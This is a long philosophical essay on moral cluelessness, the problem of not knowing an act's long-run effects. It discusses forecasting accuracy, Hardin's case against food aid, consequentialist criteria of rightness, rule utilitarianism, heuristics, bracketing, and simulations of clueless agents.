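| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
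| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists and others | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy depended more on the subject than on how far ahead people were forecasting. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons 25 years ahead better than anyone predicted border changes five years ahead, and specialists in border disputes did no better than other people at predicting those changes. Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that specialists know what to look for with nuclear weapons because a country needs certain materials and skills to build a bomb, and a government that wants one, while borders change for many different reasons.

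On average, specialists gave Pakistan a 71% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years and North Korea 72%, while the other forecasters gave both about even odds. The specialists gave Iran 52%, but Iran did not become a nuclear power. Tetlock and colleagues admit that the specialists' advantage would have quickly disappeared if Iran had built a bomb and set off a chain of proliferation among its neighbours.

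The numbers are also very small. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for all the nuclear successes. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. This scale can't distinguish a 2% risk from no risk, which is an enormous difference to someone worried about human extinction.

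People also often misjudge how small risks add up. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tetlock and colleagues warn that some people average the yearly figures and conclude that the risk for the century is also 1%. In 1997 they asked for forecasts of nuclear war over the next hundred years, so final scores won't be available until 2097.

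### Forecasts of AI

For technology there is a large and recent test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own:

| Subject | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
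| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by how long it takes a person | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public missed by the most. AI experts came closer but were also too low. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

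Company leaders mostly erred slightly in the other direction. So did *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), its authors' own review, found that progress on the things they could measure was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, with the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

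Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. The economy's slow response seems to have been easier to predict than the pace of improvement in the technology.

Todd thinks he went wrong partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. If many people reason like this, combining their forecasts won't help much. Averaging cancels out errors in opposite directions, but if a hundred forecasters are each about 20 points too low, give or take 10, their average will also be about 20 points too low.

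### Forecasts for centuries ahead

Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead whose accuracy could be measured. The few studies of shorter periods mostly find that accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Old predictions are often too vague to score, according to the funder Open Philanthropy, and scoring even a precise one may require statistics that nobody reliably collects any more.

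Extending the trends from the shorter forecasts would not reliably fill the gap. Between 5 and 25 years, the score for borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. If it kept falling in a straight line, forecasts would be no better than guesses at about 70 years. For the nuclear specialists, the same method puts that point at more than 900 years. Neither figure is credible. The longer one is based on a fall of 0.01 in the score, and it assumes that states and nuclear weapons will still exist in roughly their present form.

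Forecasting what will happen is also different from forecasting what difference an act will make. Tetlock's specialists predicted that Pakistan would test a bomb, but they didn't need to know whether sanctions would have stopped it. A donor needs to forecast the difference a donation will make. For bed nets, researchers can estimate this for the first few years by giving nets to some villages and not others. For later centuries, they would need to compare history with the nets to history without them, and they can observe only one of these.

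### Hardin's case against food aid

In 1974, the American ecologist Garrett Hardin made a forecast about the difference an act would make to later generations, and fifty years of evidence now bear on it. In an essay called *Lifeboat Ethics*, he compared each rich country to a lifeboat with fifty people aboard and room for ten more, surrounded by a hundred swimmers. If everyone climbs in, the boat sinks. He used the image to argue against both immigration and a proposed world food bank. His argument about food aid went roughly like this:

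1. Without aid, a poor country that outgrows its food supply suffers crop failures and famines, which bring its population back down.
2. With aid, the population keeps growing until the next emergency, which is larger because more people need food.
3. This can't continue for ever, because the extra people use up land, water and forests.
4. So food aid saves people now at the cost of greater suffering later, and rich countries should withhold it.

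He ended with the words "Posterity will be satisfied with nothing less." This is close to a species-level judgement, because he justified letting living people starve by appealing to the effects on everyone who would come later.

Hardin illustrated the danger with seven countries: Colombia, Ecuador, Venezuela, Morocco, Pakistan, Thailand and the Philippines. Together they had about 210 million people, as many as the United States, but their population was growing by 3.3% a year against 0.8%. After 87 years, he calculated, there would be 3.54 billion of them and only 420 million Americans. We can compare the same growth rates with United Nations population estimates after fifty years:

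| | 1974 | 2024 at Hardin's rates | 2024, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | 210 million | 1,065 million | about 580 million |
| United States | 210 million | 313 million | about 345 million |

Hardin was right that these populations would grow a lot, and Pakistan's nearly quadrupled. But growth slowed sharply almost everywhere because people chose to have fewer children. In India, which he also used as an example, women had more than five children on average in 1974 and now have about two. World cereal production more than doubled over the same fifty years, from about 1.3 to 3.1 billion tonnes, while the world's population roughly doubled. Famines have killed far fewer people since 1974 than in the fifty years before.

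Bangladesh is perhaps the hardest case for Hardin's argument. It had a terrible famine in the year he wrote, and then received large amounts of food aid. If he was right, its population should have kept growing until a worse famine came. Instead, births fell from nearly seven per woman to a little over two, rice production roughly tripled, and there has been no famine on that scale since. Aid workers and the government also promoted contraception, and in one district where health workers took it to women's homes, births fell faster than in neighbouring villages.

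The 1974 famine didn't fit Hardin's explanation very well either. Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per person that year than in the years just before and after. Floods had left many labourers without work while the price of rice rose, so they couldn't afford to eat. If famines often happen for reasons like this, letting people starve doesn't even restore the balance between population and food that Hardin wanted.

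None of this proves that food aid made later generations better off. Nobody can observe what would have happened in Bangladesh without the aid, and some economists think cheap imported grain discourages local farmers. A defender of Hardin could also say that the collapse is still coming, since modern farming has depleted groundwater and added to climate change. Hardin gave no date for the collapse, so that forecast can't be proved wrong. But he was wrong that people who have enough to eat will go on having large families.

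His conclusion also needed much more confidence than he had reason for. Suppose a shipment of grain would save a million people now but might lead to three million deaths later. Withholding it saves lives in expectation only if the probability of those later deaths is more than one-third. Hardin treated them as close to certain, based on growth rates that were about to fall.

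## Whether a moral standard must be usable

Hardin and the governments that sent grain to Bangladesh disagreed about how the grain would affect later generations, but both assumed that somebody could find out. If nobody can, one can still hold that the total consequences made sending the grain right or wrong, even though we are unlikely to learn which. Critics answer that a standard nobody can apply is false, because moral standards are meant to guide people's choices. Consequentialists who admit that their standard is hard to apply usually offer a simpler method for everyday use, though most of these methods also need forecasts.

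### The case against unusable standards

Hardly anyone thinks people can have a duty to do the impossible. Mason (2015), in *Consequentialism and Moral Responsibility*, imagines seeing through a telescope that someone is drowning in a pond a few miles away. Teleporting there would have the best consequences, but no consequentialist says anyone ought to do it.

Philosophers sum this up as "ought implies can", but Mason thinks it is unclear what "can" means. Suppose the only way to save someone's life is to beat Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, at chess. You can physically make the winning moves, but you don't know what they are. It would be strange to say you acted wrongly by losing. The donor seems to be in the same position. Some use of the money would have the best consequences over all of history, and the donor could easily make the payment, but nobody knows who should receive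 it.

Mason therefore proposes a Responsibility Constraint, which requires a theory to describe right action so that we could reasonably hold people responsible for acting rightly or wrongly. Under this constraint, if people aren't responsible for effects they can't foresee or control, those effects can't make their acts wrong.

The philosopher Frank Jackson, whom Mason quotes, similarly thought that a guide to action must be present to the agent's mind. His best-known example is a doctor with three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first is sure to bring partial relief. Of the other two, one would cure the patient completely and one would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If partial relief counts as 8, a full cure as 10 and death as −100, the first drug has an expected value of 8 and each of the others has −45. Obviously the doctor should prescribe the first.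 But if actual consequences determine rightness, the doctor knows that this is wrong, because one of the other drugs would do better. To have any chance of acting rightly, the doctor would have to risk killing the patient.

Many consequentialists accept this and say that expected consequences determine what is right. That is enough for the doctor, but it is less help to a donor whose evidence about bed nets supports a range of expected values, from very bad to very good.

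It is also unclear how much the constraint excludes. In an example from Bernard Williams, Pedro will kill twenty people unless Jim kills one of them. Williams held that if Jim refuses, Pedro, not Jim, makes the deaths happen. If people are responsible only for what they do themselves, a theory can't count Pedro's killings against Jim, and consequentialism loses much of what makes it distinctive. Mason doesn't endorse Williams's view, but thinks consequentialists who accept the constraint for teleporting have to consider what else it excludes.

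Stenseke makes a related claim about computation, the *Moral Tractability Thesis*. If a theory is meant to guide people, the problems they must solve to follow it should be tractable with the time, memory and knowledge they have. Otherwise, philosophers should revise the theory. Stenseke also thinks this could help us decide whom to blame, since a mistake about a problem too large for anyone to solve isn't a moral failing.

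That seems right about blame, but it is odd as a claim about what is right. Two health ministries might face the same choice among sixty interacting projects and settle on the same inferior plan, when only one of them had a computer that could have found the best plan in time. On this reading, only that ministry acted wrongly, even though patients in both countries went without the same treatments and both ministries could have done something better. A consequentialist who claims only to have described what makes acts right can accept the thesis anyway, because Stenseke applies it to theories only insofar as they aim to guide action.

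### The case that they survive

Consequentialists usually answer by separating the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure. *Act-utilitarianism* (Bales, 1971) argued that critics who point to practical difficulties fail to keep the two apart. A closely related Polish article, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (Bales, 1973), discusses the difficulties in detail. One is that a utilitarian who stops to compare the consequences of helping a drowning man has in effect chosen to let him drown. Another is a regress. A utilitarian choosing between acts A and B may calculate, but calculating is a third act, C. The utilitarian then has to consider whether to do A, B or C, and considering that is a fourth act.

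Bales replies that these arguments show at most that calculating is a poor way to find the right act, not that something other than consequences makes it right. The first argument itself relies on consequences, because calculating beside the water is wrong only in that the man dies. Bales gives the analogy of a person in a burning building who tries to work out from Newton's laws whether a jump from the first floor would be fatal. That person would burn to death before finishing the calculation, but nobody would conclude that Newton's laws were false.

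The comparison is less reassuring when we consider that physicists came to trust Newton's laws by making predictions and seeing what happened. Nobody has ever seen the total consequences of an act, so we can't use them to test a method for choosing acts.

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether we can keep track of it. He compares this to free will. People who believe that determinism rules out free will can infer from determinism that we are not free, but they can't reject determinism just because they want to be free. Chappell thinks it would be the same mistake to revise our view of what matters so that we always have guidance. On his view, some agents could have no guidance, and we are among them if we know nothing about whether our acts do good.

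He also uses an example to show that unforeseeable effects matter. The gods give you a box and tell you that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, but you have no idea which. Lenman thought that people should ordinarily not treat such effects as a moral concern, but it would be callous not to care which would happen, and any decent person would badly want more information.

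This seems convincing about what matters. It doesn't show that the effects would make opening the box right or wrong, since an earthquake's effects also matter enormously even though no one has acted wrongly. Mason similarly says that sunny days are good whoever is responsible for them, but that we also use an account of rightness to assess what people do. Someone could therefore agree with Chappell about what is good and with Mason about what is right. On that view, the total consequences determine how well things went, but only the foreseeable ones determine whether a person acted rightly.

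Bales thinks a criterion is useful even if it can't pick out the right act, because it tells people what to look for and lets them measure how well rules of thumb, laws and policies work. That depends on having some evidence about consequences. Doctors can estimate how far antibiotic resistance harms other patients, so a standard that counts everybody can affect what they prescribe. If we had no evidence about total consequences, we couldn't measure how well rules of thumb, laws and policies work either. We could use the standard only to explain what we should hope for and regret, and people who accepted it would make the same choices as people who had never heard of it.

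### Rules chosen for their general effects

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains that act utilitarians look at the effects of individual acts, such as the assassination of Abraham Lincoln, while rule utilitarians look at the effects of types of act, such as killing.

An example from Richard Brandt, which Bales discusses, shows why the difference matters. In wartime England, the government asks people to save fuel by heating their rooms to no more than 50°F (10°C). A French utilitarian living there reasons that most people will obey, so heating his room to 70°F won't hurt the war effort. He also reasons that if most people disobey, the war will be lost anyway, so he may as well be warm. But if everyone reasons like this, the country loses the war. A rule utilitarian asks which rule would have the best results if people generally accepted it, and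 turns the heating down.

Brad Hooker developed the best-known recent version in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). On his view, an act is wrong if the ideal code of rules forbids it. The ideal code is the one with the highest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation grew up accepting it. Hooker counts the burden of teaching the code as part of that value, so the code can't be very long or complicated. It also contains a rule that people should prevent disasters.

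The standard objection to rule consequentialism is that it sometimes requires people to obey a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. Its rule about preventing disasters avoids this problem only when the stakes are high enough. Identifying the ideal code also requires a forecast covering many generations.

*Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions?* turns this into an objection. Hooker's main argument for rule consequentialism is that it fits our confident moral judgements better than its rivals do. Derek Parfit, who defended a similar theory, appealed to a case in which you and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and you can save the child's life only by crushing a stranger's toe without consent. Most people are confident that you may. If rule consequentialism is true, you may do it only because a code that allows it has the best consequences. But hardly anyone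 who is confident of this judgement knows what effects such a code would have over the generations. Their confidence therefore isn't a response to the facts that supposedly make the act permissible, so it is no evidence for the theory, just as an opinion about taxes is no evidence about tax policy if it comes entirely from a person's social position.

A rule consequentialist could reply that societies have tried many rules and kept the ones that worked, so our inherited confidence in those rules carries some information. According to the paper, a belief isn't justified just because a population happens to have settled on the truth. We would also need some reason to think the process was reliable. It may well have been reliable about rules that let people live together, but it can't have tested their effects on future centuries.

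### Everyday rules with occasional calculation

R. M. Hare kept the consequences of each act as the standard, but in *Moral Thinking* (1981) he divided moral thought into two levels. At the *intuitive* level, people follow simple rules they learned when young and feel bad about breaking them. At the *critical* level, they work out consequences, mainly to decide which rules to teach and what to do when two rules conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with complete knowledge, unlimited speed of thought and no selfish bias, who would never need the intuitive level. Eggleston's *Act utilitarianism* (2014) classes this kind of view as indirect utilitarianism.

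Suppose you have promised to visit a friend, and breaking the promise would do slightly more good. If the ideal code forbids breaking it, Hooker says that breaking it is wrong. Hare would say that breaking it is the right act, but that a well-brought-up person would probably keep the promise, and that we should be glad such people exist. Hare avoids the complaint about obeying rules when they do no good, but his view requires people to feel bound by a rule while believing that its authority comes only from its usefulness.

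They also have to know when to calculate. An official who wants to lie to the public can usually find an argument that the case is special. Hare thought people should distrust such arguments, because people judge consequences poorly when their own interests are involved. Deciding whether to calculate also takes thought, so Bales's regress returns. People can stop it by settling on a policy in advance, such as calculating only when two rules conflict, but they need some evidence that the policy works.

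### Heuristics for clueless agents

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) distinguish between what it is rational to do and how it is rational to decide. They think philosophers have made little progress on the first question when the long-run effects are unknown. They also think that using ranges of probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because every rule for doing so gives wrong answers in some cases. One rule, for example, permits a person to spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park instead of going to work.

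The second question seems easier. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-run effects. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide, or compare a few options with simple models. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should think briefly, and only about the near future.

One reason to decide like this is that thinking takes time and effort, and these cost more than they gain when little is at stake. The other is that using more information can make a forecast worse. For a statistical model, the average squared error of a prediction is

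irreducible error + bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the predictions are off on average, and *variance* is how much they would change if we fitted the model to different data. A model with more inputs usually has less bias, but it also fits accidental patterns in the data, which raises its variance. Thorstad and Mogensen give the example of predicting how long a car will last. The car's make and model are useful inputs, but adding the driver's weight will probably make the predictions worse.

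With invented numbers, and leaving out the irreducible error, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Bias | Variance | Error | Error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 4 | 13 | 9.4 |
| Detailed | 1 | 25 | 26 | 3.5 |

The simple model does better until there is enough data to reduce the detailed model's variance. Nobody has data on how getting up early affects the distant future, so a detailed model of that effect may be worse than no model.

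*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why methods that work at a local scale should also work over the very long term. Thorstad and Mogensen mention a rule for predicting tennis matches: if you recognise only one of the players, bet on that one. Researchers know this rule does well because they compared its predictions with the results of matches, but nobody can compare a rule for charitable giving with the results a thousand years later. This limits what anyone can claim for the heuristics, though it is not a reason to prefer a detailed forecast that nobody can check either.

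### Setting aside what cannot be compared

The theory of *bracketing* would let the donor ignore some consequences on principle, not just to save effort. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that we should base decisions on the effects we aren't clueless about. They use a simplified version of the choice between nets and a wish. A net is worth 10 to the child it saves, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 with the wish, but the larger population makes it anything from 0.3 to 0.8 with the nets.

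| | Present children | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | −70 to 5 | −60 to 15 |
| Wish | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The totals don't show whether the nets or the wish would do more good, but only because they include future generations. If the donor sets those generations aside, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

The simplest version sets aside each person whose prospects we can't compare, and this can go badly wrong. In the next example, there are two situations, and nobody has any idea how likely each one is. The three numbers are the benefits to Ann, Bob and Cat.

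| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Bob does better with A in the first situation and with B in the second, and the reverse is true for Cat. If we set them both aside, only Ann is left, and she prefers A. But in either situation, A produces a total of 11 and B produces 20.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that looks for the largest groups whose combined prospects we can compare. Here the largest such group is all three people, so B wins. In the nets case it is the two children, so the nets still win. If there are several such groups and they favour different options, this version gives no answer.

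Both versions can also produce circles. Suppose there are now three options, and only Ann and Bob are affected:

| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Option B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| Option C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

We have to set Bob aside when comparing A with B and B with C, and Ann prefers A to B and B to C. But we can compare the totals for C and A, and C's is higher in both situations. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Somebody with these preferences might pay a small fee to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to get C back.

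To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues first exclude any plan with a step that is clearly worse for everyone taken together, and apply bracketing only to the plans that remain. Paying three fees to end up with C again is clearly worse than keeping it, so they exclude that plan. They aren't confident that this is the best fix. It may handle some decisions badly, such as whether to gather information that would change which people we can compare.

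It is also hard to decide what to set aside. If an act changes who is born, it may be impossible to ask how a particular future person would fare under each option. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead. This makes the method easier to apply, but it is hard to see why the region a benefit falls in should matter morally.

Bracketing usually favours help in the near future. A donor who follows it has to accept that the effects it leaves out may be far larger than the ones it counts. With the figures above, choosing the nets could mean an expected loss of 60 when choosing the wish would have gained 6.

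### Clueless agents in a simulation

One way to compare such methods is to build artificial agents and see how they do. Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote *The Learning Trap* and the code for its simulations in July 2026. The person who submitted the essay to the competition on cluelessness reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, an agent has 500 turns. On each turn it can try one of ten projects or do nothing. A project's true value per turn is equally likely to be positive or negative, and trying a project gives the agent a rough indication of its value. Over 300 runs the average totals were as follows:

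| Agent | Average total |
|---|---|
| Uses exact probabilities | 661 |
| Uses a range of probabilities and picks at random among the options it can't rank | 670 |
| Uses the same range and does nothing unless a project looks good across all of it | 0 |
| Picks projects at random throughout | near 0 |

An agent that knew the best project from the start would have averaged about 770. The difference between the first two agents could easily be due to chance. The agent that picked at random among unranked options learned from each choice, and after a hundred turns it usually had only one or two options left. The cautious agent did not act in any of the 300 runs, because it required evidence that it could get only by acting.

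The second simulation removed the feedback. The agent chose once between two acts with equal and opposite values, and its evidence favoured neither. Its best guess did no better than a coin toss.

In the third, an agent earned 1 per turn by staying with something familiar. It could also try something new, which would either earn 2 per turn from then on or do 50 units of harm and teach the agent to go back. Let *p* be the probability that the new thing is good, and *T* the number of turns. Trying it gains *T* if it is good. If it is bad, it loses 51, because the agent also misses a turn's ordinary earnings. So trying it is better if *pT* is greater than 51(1 − *p*), or

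*p* > 51/(*T* + 51).

With 10 turns, exploring is better only if *p* is above 0.84, but with 500 turns the threshold falls to 0.09. An agent that knows only that *p* is between 0.15 and 0.9 should therefore explore if it has 500 turns, since the whole range is above the threshold. With 250 turns the threshold is 0.17, which is inside the range, so the agent cannot tell whether exploring is better.

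DiGiovanni, whose argument was the target, replied that he had never recommended doing nothing by default. He added that it is much easier to discover some new considerations than to discover all those that could reverse the verdict, and that we don't know how many turns we have. These are good replies to the third simulation, where a single try reveals everything relevant. The first simulation still shows how much agents can lose by treating inaction as the safe choice. But its agents learn a project's value soon after trying it, whereas the donor is in the same position as the agents in the second simulation when it comes to effects centuries away.

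### Whether the original calculation comes back

Adopting a rule or heuristic is itself an act with long-run effects. Someone who can't tell whether one gift of nets makes history better may be no better able to judge the rule "Give nets". In the earlier example, the nets were worth anything from −199 to 201 lives. If a million donors follow the rule and each gift pushes later history in the same unknown direction, the range becomes −199 million to 201 million lives, which raises the stakes without making it any clearer whether the result is good.

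Thorstad and Mogensen deny that judging a way of deciding is just judging another act. In one of their examples, Frank buys the shares that his evidence favours, but only because voices in his head told him to. His choice is rational even though he made it irrationally. It can also be rational to adopt an irrational way of deciding. If a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open the safe, it would be rational to make yourself temporarily irrational, because the threats would then be useless. So a way of deciding isn't good simply because it leads to the right act, or because it would be right to adopt it.

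This shows that the two questions can have different answers, but not how to recognise a good way of deciding when nobody sees the results. For bed nets, people have seen some of the results. Health workers have handed out nets for decades and counted the deaths, so the rule "Give where trials show that fewer children die" has good support for the near future. Someone applying Hare's critical thinking or Hooker's ideal code can use the same evidence, but to reach a verdict on the whole of history they also need a reason to leave out the part nobody has seen. Bracketing supplies a principled reason. Thorstad and Mogensen offer a more modest one, that modelling the far future probably wouldn't improve everyday decisions.

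### Whether rival theories escape

Thorstad and Mogensen say that most non-consequentialists agree with Rawls that welfare doesn't matter less because it comes later. These non-consequentialists may therefore face much the same problem, as Greaves suggested. W. D. Ross, who thought people have several basic duties, including keeping promises and doing good, recognised the problem in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He wrote that almost any act will in time bring good or evil to many people, so there are always reasons for or against it that we know nothing about.

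Having duties besides the duty to do good doesn't always help the donor decide. Suppose the donor has promised the money to a friend, and keeping the promise counts for as much as saving half a life. If the duty to do good covers all the later effects of the nets, it could count for anything from 201 lives in favour of breaking the promise to 199 lives against. Ross's donor then can't tell which duty is stronger, and is no better able to decide than a utilitarian.

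A ban on risking harm can be even harder to apply. Suppose a car journey, by changing who is born, eventually causes a thousand deaths and prevents a thousand others. For a utilitarian, the deaths caused and prevented cancel out. But if causing a death counts twice as heavily as preventing one, the journey scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, and it would be better to stay at home and do as little as possible. Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that many non-consequentialists are committed to a conclusion like this.

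They can reply that the risk to each person is what counts, and that the journey is as likely to lower that risk as to raise it for any possible victim. This is the same appeal to symmetry that consequentialists make in simple cases, and it doesn't help with the nets either.

*Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions?* extends its objection to Scanlon's account of promises, because that account depends partly on social effects. The objection does not apply to Kant's case against the lying promise. Kant also thought people have a duty to help others, but he left them some freedom to decide whom to help and how much. A donor can fulfil this duty by helping a child this year, and needs to know only that the net will probably work.

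Duties of beneficence can therefore be usable if they concern needs that people can foresee. But anyone who limits the duties this way has to explain why other effects don't count. If the reason is that nobody can foresee those effects, a consequentialist who accepts bracketing can give the same reason.
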